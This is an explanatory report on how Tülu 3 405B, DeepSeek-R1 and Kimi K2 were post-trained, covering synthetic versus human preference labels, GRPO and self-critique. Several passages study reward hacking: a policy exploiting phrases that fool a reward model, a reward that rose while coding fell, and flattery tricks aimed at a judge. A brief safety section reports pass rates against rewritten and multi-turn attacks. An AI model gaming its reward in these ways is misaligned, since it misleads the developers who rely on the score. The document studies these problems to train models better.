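Meta does not report training the 405B model without rejection sampling or comparing 10 answers per prompt with 30. It also does not compare mathematics data filtered only by final answer with data that also passed the stepwise reward model, or give scores before and after DPO. The findings about self-generated code and the over-strict filter are among the few published on such choices for a model of this size, but Meta reports only the direction of each effect.

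## Tülu 3 405B: an open recipe, and how synthetic labels compare with human ones

Meta released the base version of Llama 3.1 405B along with the finished assistant, so other developers could align it in their own way. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, did this with Tülu 3. It published the recipe in November 2024 with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and added the 405-billion-parameter model in January 2025. The training data and code are public. People supplied most of Meta's preference labels and a language model supplied Ai2's, so the two assistants allow a rough comparison of human and synthetic labels on the same base model.

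### From skills to preference pairs

Ai2 began with a list of skills, including mathematics, programming, instruction following and safety, and collected prompts for each. Where public datasets had too few, it had a language model write more from the point of view of many invented people, for variety. The SFT set has about 939,000 prompts. Ai2 kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it, and otherwise had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new one.

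Ai2 followed the UltraFeedback procedure to build the preference data. GPT-4o rated each model's answer from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and Ai2 picked the rejected one from those with a lower average. Some answers came from Tülu 3 after SFT, so part of the data was on-policy.

Averaging the ratings has the same weakness as a single overall score. An answer rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 averages 4.0 and ranks above one rated 4, 4, 4 and 3, which averages 3.75, even if the 1 is for truthfulness.

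This recipe does not use a trained reward model to filter data. Ai2 trained one with 8 billion parameters, but used it to initialize another network in the reinforcement learning stage. Ai2 also tried rejection sampling, which Meta used in all six rounds of Llama 3.1, but found the gains too small to justify the computation. Openly available judge models often failed to pick the best of several answers, and results were better when the judge could also choose the original answer.

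Ai2 then ran DPO with a correction for length:

loss = −log σ( (β/n₁) · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − (β/n₂) · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and its log-probability rises by 5, while the rejected answer has 400 tokens and its log-probability falls by 20. Ordinary DPO gives the rejected answer four times as much influence on the gap. The corrected loss counts both equally, because each changed by 0.05 per token. With β at 5, the value Ai2 used, each contributes 0.25.

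### Choices made on the 8B model

Ai2 tested its choices for the preference data on the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding the policy's own answers gave a higher average score than using only other models' answers. One would expect this from the loss, since lowering the probability of an answer the policy would hardly ever produce does little to correct the mistakes it does make.

More unique prompts also helped, but extra answer pairs for the same prompts helped little. Prompts the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones.

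The choice of judge mattered less. Ai2 compared three of OpenAI's models with the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and the models trained on their labels had average scores within about a point of one another. An openly available judge could therefore have replaced GPT-4o with little loss of quality, at least for an 8B policy. All five judges were much stronger than that policy. Ai2 did not repeat the comparison for the 405B policy, which has the same size and base model as the Llama 3.1 405B judge.

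### Scores at 405 billion parameters

Ai2's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, gives scores after each training stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The last column shows scores for Meta's assistant, which Ai2 tested in the same way.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
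| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 38.5 |
| Safety, six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

In the HumanEval figures, a task counts as solved if any of ten programs passes the tests, so the figures are not comparable with the pass@1 scores given earlier for other models. They are also so close to 100% that they could hardly show an improvement.

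DPO raised the 405B model's AlpacaEval win rate by 19.4 points, far more than chance could explain. The smaller models gained 21.1 and 23.3 points in the same stage. After all stages, the 405B model's win rate was 51.4%, barely above the 70B model's 49.8%, although the 405B model was clearly better at mathematics. This may be because both models learned to converse from the same judge's preferences.

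On MATH, DPO lowered the 405B model's score by 3.5 points, more than chance would explain, but raised the 8B model's by 10.5 and the 70B model's by 8.6. The smaller models could learn from solutions by much stronger ones, but many of the models that answered the prompts were probably weaker at mathematics than the 405B model. The training settings may also have been less suitable, since Ai2 could do little tuning at this size.

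Tülu 3 405B has a large lead over Meta's assistant only on AlpacaEval, at 51.4% against 38.5%. The two are within 2.4 points on every other test in the table. Ai2 therefore matched Meta on these benchmarks using preference labels from GPT-4o instead of people, but much else differed between the recipes, including the prompts, the SFT answers and the final stage.

The choice of judge may also explain part of the lead on AlpacaEval. The judge is GPT-4 Turbo, and Ai2 used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, both to write SFT answers and to label pairs. In Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage, training on a teacher's text produced a much larger bias than DPO did. But after SFT alone, Tülu 3 405B was eight points behind Meta's assistant, so the SFT answers cannot account for the lead by themselves.

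Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) emphasised that Tülu 3 405B surpassed DeepSeek V3. Most of that lead comes from the safety tests. Tülu 3 405B averages 80.7 against DeepSeek V3's 75.9 across all tests, but 80.0 against 79.0 when the safety tests are excluded. DeepSeek V3 scored 5.2 points higher on MATH.

### Did RLVR help the largest model most?

Ai2 reports that RLVR raised MATH scores more at 405B than at 70B or 8B. The scores on the model card agree.

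| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Change from RLVR | Change since SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 | +12.2 |
| 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +0.7 | +9.3 |
| 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | +7.4 | +3.9 |

With 5,000 questions, a gain on MATH has to be almost two points to be distinguishable from chance, and only the 405B model's gain is that large. Nearly half of that gain recovered points the model had lost during DPO, and its overall improvement since the end of SFT was the smallest of any model size.

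The models also trained on different problems. RLVR for the smaller models mixed GSM8K and MATH problems with IFEval-style instructions. For the 405B model, Ai2 found that MATH problems alone worked better, and suggests that larger models benefit more from difficult, specialised data. A simpler explanation is that the model already solved 94% of GSM8K. When nearly all answers to a problem are correct, nearly all get the same reward, and the policy has little to learn from them. In either case, the 405B run used only the kind of problem in the MATH test, so it gives little evidence about whether size by itself increases the benefit of RLVR.

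Computing limits cut the run short. Ai2 used 256 GPUs, 16 to write solutions and 240 for training. Each iteration took about 35 minutes, 25 of them for training. The algorithm, PPO, needs a second network called the value model to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will get. Ai2 limited the value model to 8 billion parameters to save computation. Ai2 released the last checkpoint saved before the run ended. The MATH score had not levelled off, so a longer run might have raised it further.

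No other score in the table clearly changed during this stage. GSM8K rose by 1.3 points and IFEval by 1.0, both within the margin of error.

### Tests kept aside until the end

A developer who tries many recipes and keeps the highest-scoring one will overestimate how good it is. If 20 recipes are equally good and chance moves each one's score by about a point (one standard deviation), the best of them will appear about 1.9 points better than average. This advantage should disappear on a second set of tests.

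Ai2 therefore divided its benchmarks into a development set, which it used to choose data and settings, and an unseen set, which it ran only after fixing the recipe. The development set includes every test in the tables above. The unseen set had a counterpart for each main skill. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, tested knowledge, BigCodeBench tested programming, and IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), a new set of constraints, tested instruction following.

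The clearest failure was in instruction following, where the models did far worse on the new constraints than on IFEval's. The 8B model's later result on IFBench fits this pattern, though here too the new constraints may simply be harder.

The 405B scores on the model card all come from the development set. Ai2 selected most of the recipe on smaller models, so lucky choices at 405B are less likely to have raised the scores. Even so, the gain on MATH shows progress on a familiar kind of problem, and the comparison with Meta favours Ai2 to the extent that Ai2 designed its recipe around these tests.

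### What the same money buys

Ai2 never trained a version of Tülu 3 on human preference labels. At $1.30 each, labels for the roughly 360,000 pairs used for the 405B model would have cost about $470,000. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give the per-label price in *Human or Synthetic?*, which compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to hold helpful conversations and to summarize Reddit posts.

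Banerjee and colleagues generated their synthetic data with Ai2's 8B model after SFT, which wrote the conversations and two final answers to each. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, then compared the two answers 32 times, randomizing their order, and the majority choice became the label. A helpfulness pair cost about one cent. For human data, they used existing datasets and assumed a cost of $1.30 per pair, based on what an earlier Anthropic project had paid crowdworkers.

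| Budget for helpfulness data | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

Each model went through SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs. Training used LoRA, which saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared the models' answers with reference answers from public test sets.

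In conversation, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. More synthetic data added little or did harm. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Training on up to $1,000 of human data from HelpSteer3, Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer2, barely improved the models. With $13,000 of it, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not.

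Banerjee and colleagues say human data needs roughly a hundred times the budget to catch up with synthetic data, but their results don't support so precise a figure. Synthetic data did well at $200 to $400, and human data had caught up by $13,000, which is 33 to 65 times as much. They tested no HelpSteer3 budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up earlier.

In summarization, human data did worse than synthetic data at every budget. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 pairs of human data, and recovered only with about 6,000 pairs.

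The early plateau of synthetic data fits Lambert's rule of thumb that machine labels are consistent but biased. Qwen3's individual votes matched its final label 91.9% of the time on helpfulness pairs, so more votes or more pairs would mostly have repeated the same preferences. The plateau could also come from the answers, since an 8B model wrote all of them. Ai2 used much stronger models for Tülu 3, so its synthetic data might level off later and at a higher quality.

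Judging was the largest expense. For helpfulness, it cost about $1,053, compared with $16 for writing the conversations. Using one vote per pair instead of 32 would have cut the total to about $50 and changed roughly 8% of the labels. A developer who accepts this extra noise could make the price difference far larger than Banerjee and colleagues assumed.

### Labels or answers?

Comparing human and synthetic datasets at equal budgets does not isolate the value of a human label, because the datasets also contained different prompts and answers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the human source that did worst, shows how much these differences can matter. It counts a Reddit comment as preferred if it got a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. Training on this data left all three models worse at conversation than before. Reddit scores depend on humour and visibility as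 well as helpfulness, and the comments do not read much like an assistant's answers. The synthetic conversations, in contrast, followed the format of the Anthropic dataset that the helpfulness test came from.

The evaluation may have favoured synthetic data too. In summarization, the judge was told to put length and format before content, and models trained on human data averaged 213 tokens, against 92 for those trained on synthetic data. The shorter summaries would have had an advantage even if they covered the post less well. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against annotations by two of the paper's authors. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the two annotators in 72% and 76% of cases, and they agreed with each other in 80%. But the check covered only 50 comparisons per task, too few to reveal a modest bias.

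A fairer comparison puts both kinds of label on the same answers. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) does this with 155,577 pairs of answers from Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Each pair has one label from a visitor to the site and one from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers used the data to train reward models, by default with only half a billion parameters, rather than an assistant directly.

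Instead of treating all labels alike, they gave each training pair its own weight:

total loss = w₁ · loss₁ + w₂ · loss₂ + ... + wₙ · lossₙ

Each pair's weight starts at 1. The method calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the trained model's loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons. It then raises the weights of pairs that reduce this loss, lowers the others, and trains again. Ordinary filtering is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

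Driss and colleagues first tested this on human labels alone, with science, mathematics and code comparisons as the target. The weighted reward model had a loss of 0.578 on held-out comparisons, 15% less than the unweighted one and also less than the 0.619 of the best filtering method they tried. The unweighted model, trained on over 150,000 human choices, must therefore have had a loss of about 0.68 on these technical questions, barely better than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score. Its accuracy may have been better than this suggests, since a few confident mistakes can raise the average loss a great deal.

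With learned weights, a mixture of human and Gemini labels gave better results than either source alone or the same mixture with equal weights. Banerjee and colleagues had found no such benefit from mixing. When they split $13,000 between the two sources, Llama's win rate in summarization was 52% to 56%, below the 59% for human data alone. They weighted every pair equally and had no trusted set for judging which labels were reliable.

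The weighting method depends on such a set, which for technical questions contained 6,796 comparisons labelled by qualified people or checked by a verifier. This suggests that human labels could have a smaller role than they did in Llama 3.1, with a few thousand careful labels used to identify which of several hundred thousand machine labels are worth training on. Driss and colleagues found that weights learned with a small model can also help a substantially larger one. However, their models had at most billions of parameters, and no one has tested the method on data for a policy as large as Tülu 3 405B.

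## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2: checked answers for some tasks, judged answers for the rest

Ai2 used reinforcement learning on checked answers only as the last stage of training Tülu 3 405B, and limited computing power cut that stage short. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built most of DeepSeek-R1's training around this method. R1 came out in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released Kimi K2 six months later. Both are mixture-of-experts models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and K2 has about one trillion, of which 32 billion are active.

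DeepSeek and Moonshot used programs to check answers wherever they could. For writing, advice and conversation, which still needed a judge, DeepSeek trained separate reward models, while Moonshot had K2 compare its own answers.

### Rules in place of a reward model

DeepSeek began with an experiment called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which it ran reinforcement learning on the base version of its previous model, DeepSeek-V3, without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The prompts were problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025), two rules determined the reward. An answer earned an accuracy reward if its final result matched the reference answer or, for code, if the program passed a set of tests. It earned a format reward if the model kept its reasoning separate from its answer. The two rewards had equal weight.

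Guo and colleagues did not use a learned reward model here because they had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. They add that retraining the reward model to fix each flaw would take a lot of computation and complicate the process.

Reward hacking is a bigger danger in reinforcement learning than in filtering. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes a reward model overrate a wrong solution. Such answers remain rare in a filtered training set, but in reinforcement learning the policy gets a high reward each time it uses the phrase, so it learns to use it more often. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers, so the phrase would have appeared thousands of times even at the original rate. Nvidia's reward model had done only moderately better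 than guessing on the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench, so a learned scorer of that time would have made many errors that a policy could exploit.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. The policy writes 16 answers, and each gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

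If four of the 16 answers are correct and only accuracy counts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

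Unlike PPO, GRPO needs no value model, which saves a great deal of memory at this size. A value model's estimates are also hard to get right when the policy reasons at length, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning.

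DeepSeek set the penalty for drifting from the reference model at 0.001, a tenth of the value Meta used for its smaller Llama 2 models, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move a long way from where it started.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when its most common answer across several attempts was scored. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its reasoning. Nobody had shown it examples of this behavior, although the web pages in its pre-training data contained plenty of worked reasoning, some of it written by OpenAI's models.

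### What the rules could check

A rule is only as reliable as the reference answer or tests it uses. Meta's code pipeline had a weakness here because one model wrote both the solution and its tests. DeepSeek had a similar problem with 7,655 contest problems whose official tests are secret. It had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs, then filtered the tests using solutions that people had submitted to the contest sites. It used correct submissions to find and discard faulty tests, then chose from the rest those that caught errors in incorrect submissions.

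DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. R1 scored very low on the harder olympiad proofs but much better on short-answer problems, which is consistent with this choice. The 22,000 science questions were multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a guess earned the full accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It also did badly at writing and open-ended questions, which it had not been trained on.

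### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek started again from the same base model and trained R1 in four stages.

The first stage was SFT on a few thousand examples, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mostly to make the reasoning pleasant to read.

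DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, much as it had for R1-Zero, and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The added reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning in one language.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the improved model to build a much larger SFT set by rejection sampling. The model generated several answers to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. When a simple rule could not compare the model's answer with the reference answer, DeepSeek gave both to DeepSeek-V3, along with the question, and had it judge whether the model's answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3 acted here as a generative reward model, but judging an answer against a reference is easier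 than judging it without one, which requires working out the solution.

That produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the SFT data for DeepSeek-V3.

| Category | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
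| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

General tasks make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens. If the SFT loss weights every token equally, mathematics and code dominated this stage even more than they dominated the example count.

The final stage was reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks. Rules still determined the reward for reasoning problems, and two learned reward models scored the rest.

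DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the two answers in random order. DeepSeek kept a pair only if the average difference between the two answers' scores was large enough. It also made sure that chosen and rejected answers were similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to score long answers higher. The reward model has the same architecture as R1, plus an output layer that produces a score. It scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

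The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Unlike the other reward model, it scores the reasoning as well as the final answer, because the reasoning may contain harmful information even if the final answer is a refusal.

### What each stage raised and lowered

Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. In this selection from their results, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions with short answers.

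| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | First RL | Large SFT | Final RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
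| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first two columns show separate models, so the lower AIME score after the cold start does not mean that training reduced a model's mathematical ability. The cold-start model was trained to imitate a few thousand solutions, while R1-Zero was trained on millions of its own. Those examples still put the cold-start model about 25 points ahead of R1-Zero on IFEval and AlpacaEval and 23 points ahead on Arena-Hard, so a base model apparently needs few examples to learn to respond like an assistant.

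The first round of reinforcement learning is the most informative about transfer, because it trained the 671-billion-parameter model only on reasoning problems. Scores rose by 15 points on AIME, 6 on LiveCodeBench and almost 10 on MMLU-Pro. Part of the MMLU-Pro gain comes from direct training, because the test is multiple-choice and the training problems included multiple-choice science questions. On the conversation benchmarks, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. IFEval did not change. Guo and colleagues conclude that this stage had only a limited effect on benchmarks that measure user preference.

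The SimpleQA score is an exception. It rose by about ten points in the same stage, although the reasoning problems included no questions of this type. The cold-start model had scored far below R1-Zero on this test, so the training may have restored access to facts learned in pre-training.

After the large SFT stage, the Aider-Polyglot score rose 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the added software engineering data. Scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval each rose about 6 points. The SimpleQA score fell 3 points, and the score on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, fell from 91.9 to 86.4 before recovering in the final stage.

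The largest gains in conversation came in the final stage, when AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. AIME and LiveCodeBench each improved by less than two points. Guo and colleagues describe the gains in mathematics and code as marginal, but R1's rating on the programming contest site Codeforces rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The rules for code still applied in this stage, so the Codeforces gain may not have come from the new rewards.

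The jump in conversation scores may partly reflect overlap between R1's training and the Arena-Hard benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the pairs for the helpfulness reward model using the instructions given to Arena-Hard's judge. R1 therefore trained on the benchmark's criteria, including its instructions to prefer concise answers and look for missing information, though not on the preferences of the benchmark's actual judge, a GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval uses its own instructions, and scores on it rose even more, so the overlap probably does not explain the whole gain.

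### A reward that rose while coding fell

DeepSeek used the preference rewards and general prompts only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In its documented example, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's coding results fell.

This is over-optimization across categories. The reward model was trained only on questions that require no extended reasoning, and it scored only the final answer. It was not trained to detect a loss of programming skill, so the policy's helpfulness score could rise at the expense of that skill. A developer who watched only the reward, or only a conversation benchmark, would have seen steady improvement.

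DeepSeek's remedy was to stop early. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers R1, describes the order of the stages as part of the protection, with learned rewards feasible at the end only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. The coding example gives some reason to doubt that robust reasoning is enough, since the losses occurred when the preference reward was used for too long. Using that reward only briefly gave better protection, and the rule-based problems that remained in the mix probably did too.

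For tasks without a reliable reward, Guo and colleagues used human-annotated supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They call longer training on such tasks an open challenge. The 400 steps produced a large gain in conversation scores, but were fewer than the 10,400 steps R1-Zero trained for on checkable problems.

### Kimi K2 compares its own answers

Moonshot wanted to use reinforcement learning for open-ended tasks on a larger scale. Its report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), describes a judge that changes along with the policy.

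K2's training began with SFT on largely synthetic data. Moonshot's earlier model K1.5 and several specialist models wrote candidate answers, and language models or people filtered them. Moonshot focused most on tool use. It collected more than 3,000 real tools, had models invent over 20,000 others, and generated thousands of simulated agents with different sets of tools. Each task had a rubric, a written list of success criteria. One model played the user, another program simulated the tools, and a judge model kept only the attempts that met the rubric. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran the code instead of simulating the results.

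Moonshot likens this to large-scale rejection sampling and reports significant improvements from training on the filtered data, but gives no figures. Meta had found no gain from rejection sampling for tool use in Llama 3.1. A rubric that checks intermediate steps may work better than a single score for the final answer, but the two pipelines differ in too many other ways to tell.

Moonshot then trained the model with reinforcement learning on checkable and open-ended tasks together. The checkable tasks included mathematics, science, logic puzzles, contest programming and real software problems from GitHub. For mathematics, science and logic, Moonshot measured how often the SFT model solved each problem and used only problems of moderate difficulty.

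Moonshot interprets "checkable" more broadly than DeepSeek, and its scorers can make errors that an answer key cannot. A program checks whether an answer stays within a word limit, but a language model decides whether it follows subtler instructions. Another check flags answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Moonshot also trained a judge to check answers sentence by sentence for claims that the source text doesn't support.

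For open-ended prompts, K2 plays two roles. As the actor, it writes several answers. As the critic, it compares them in pairs against written criteria and ranks them. There are three sets of criteria:

- Core criteria describe the kind of assistant Moonshot wants. Answers should be clear and relevant, keep a conversation flowing, and stay objective without flattering the user.
- Prescriptive criteria forbid known tricks for winning a judge's favour. An answer must not open by praising the question or include sentences explaining why it is a good answer.
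- Criteria written by annotators apply to particular kinds of prompt.

The critic may weigh most of these against its own judgement, but Moonshot can make some of them mandatory. K2 learned to act as a critic during SFT, from public and internal preference data.

Once every answer has a reward r, training minimises the following loss, averaged over the answers to a prompt:

loss = ( r − r̄ − τ · log( π(A) / π_old(A) ) )²

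r̄ is the average reward for the prompt, π_old is the policy that wrote the answers, and τ controls the size of the change. The loss for an answer is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ. If τ is 1 and the average reward is 0.25, an answer with reward 1 should become about 2.1 times as probable, and one with reward 0 about 0.78 times as probable. Like Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimization, the loss has a finite target. Probabilities must add up to 1, so training can only approximate these targets.

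### How checkable tasks keep the critic up to date

Meta updated its Llama 2 reward models with new human comparisons for each version. Moonshot gets new labels from the tasks whose answers can be checked.

For example, given a mathematics problem whose answer is 17, K2 might write a plain solution that arrives at 17 and a more polished one that arrives at 19. The verifier shows that the first is correct, so Moonshot can train the critic to prefer it. With many such pairs, the critic should learn to detect mistakes and not to favour polish. Moonshot repeats this training throughout reinforcement learning, using K2's latest answers, and claims that it also improves the critic's judgement of tasks with no answer key.

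For that claim to hold, training on mathematics and code must make the critic better at judging essays or advice, and the improved critic must then lead the policy to write better ones. Moonshot asserts both, and says the result was better performance in areas including creative writing and understanding what users want.

Kimi K2 did well in conversation. In July 2025, visitors to Chatbot Arena ranked it fifth overall and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 votes. Its win rate was 85.0% on the creative writing part of a new version of Arena-Hard, ahead of the next best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 72.8%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%. On Moonshot's own Chinese test, it won 64.6% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 and lost 16.6%, but Moonshot does not say who judged them.

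These results do not test the claim of transfer, because they all describe the finished model. The Kimi K2 report has no scores between stages like those for R1. K2 could be good at conversation because of its base model, its SFT data, the human-written criteria or the preference data first used to train the critic. Moonshot also mixed hand-picked examples into reinforcement learning to prevent forgetting, and credits them with substantially better results across categories.

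Moonshot doesn't report how often the critic agreed with people about open-ended answers before and after its training on checked answers, which could have tested the first step. It also doesn't report training K2 twice, once with a critic that kept learning and once with a frozen one, which would be needed to test the second.

Some transfer is plausible, because many open-ended answers contain facts, calculations or chains of reasoning, and a critic that has learned to find errors in mathematics might also find them there. It is less clear why training on mathematics would help a critic recognise a good poem. K2's largest lead was in creative writing, which is hard to attribute to what it learned from answer keys. The written criteria or the preference data seem more likely explanations.

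The loop also leaves a gap in its protection against over-optimization. The checked pairs keep the critic up to date with K2's latest answers to mathematics and code problems, but if K2 learns a new way to raise its essay scores without writing better essays, no verifier will detect it. The prescriptive criteria cover two such tricks, presumably because Moonshot had seen them in training, but they can't target tricks that nobody has noticed yet.

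The criteria discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should on questions with no settled answer. Human reviewers could also miss this fault, because a confident answer tends to read well.

### Comparing the two solutions

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 |
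|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tasks | Answer keys and tests | Answer keys and tests |
| Open-ended tasks | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | K2 ranks its own answers against written criteria |
| Source of the judge's training | Mostly machine-labelled pairs for helpfulness, labelled answers for safety | Preference data, then checked answers during training |
| Protection against reward hacking | Preference rewards only in the last 400 steps | Rules against known tricks and a critic that keeps learning |
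| Scores after each stage | Published | Not published |

DeepSeek uses the learned reward only briefly. Its method is simple, and the published scores show roughly what each stage contributed. The drawback is that R1 gets little of the reinforcement learning that made it good at mathematics when it comes to open-ended tasks. Moonshot's method allows more of this training on such tasks, and its judge can improve along with the policy, but the evidence that the judge stays reliable is much weaker.

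The bias that judges show towards their own students also works differently when K2 judges itself. The critic compares only answers that K2 wrote, so it cannot favour K2's text over another model's. It may still overrate features typical of K2, and it will not recognise an error that comes from something false that K2 learned.

The two models' benchmark scores cannot show which method is better. R1 scored higher on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 69.6%), and K2 scored higher on IFEval (89.8% to 83.3%). But R1 reasons at length before it answers, while Moonshot tested K2 without extended reasoning and with a limit of 8,192 tokens on most benchmarks. Moonshot had also penalised K2 during reinforcement learning for answers that exceeded a token budget, which varied by type of task.

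Moonshot tested both models for safety, using automatically generated attacks and human reviewers. Neither was consistently safer. When an attacker kept rewriting a request for harmful content, K2 passed 92.2% of the tests and R1 passed 72.6%. When the attacker built up to the request over several turns, R1 passed 80.4% and K2 passed 64.7%. Each combination of topic and attack had three to six prompts, so smaller differences mean little. DeepSeek used a dedicated safety reward model for R1, while Moonshot had one model write attacks for K2 and another judge the responses, but DeepSeek's method gave R1 no clear advantage.

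### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4

Both companies released larger models in 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, K3 has 104 billion active parameters, about three times as many as K2. It would therefore need about three times as much computation per token as K2 to judge its own answers. Moonshot's announcement does not describe the training method and refers readers to a technical report.

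DeepSeek has moved away from training one model on all rewards together. Its *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek first trains a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics, coding, tool-using agents or instruction following. It trains each expert with SFT on examples from its area, then with GRPO using what it calls reward models tailored to specific success criteria. These may not be learned scorers, since DeepSeek also called R1's answer-checking rules a reward model.

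DeepSeek then combines the experts through on-policy distillation. A single student model writes its own answers, and the experts act as teachers. At each position, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token, π(t), with the teacher's, π_T(t), and reduces the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ π(t) · log( π(t) / π_T(t) )

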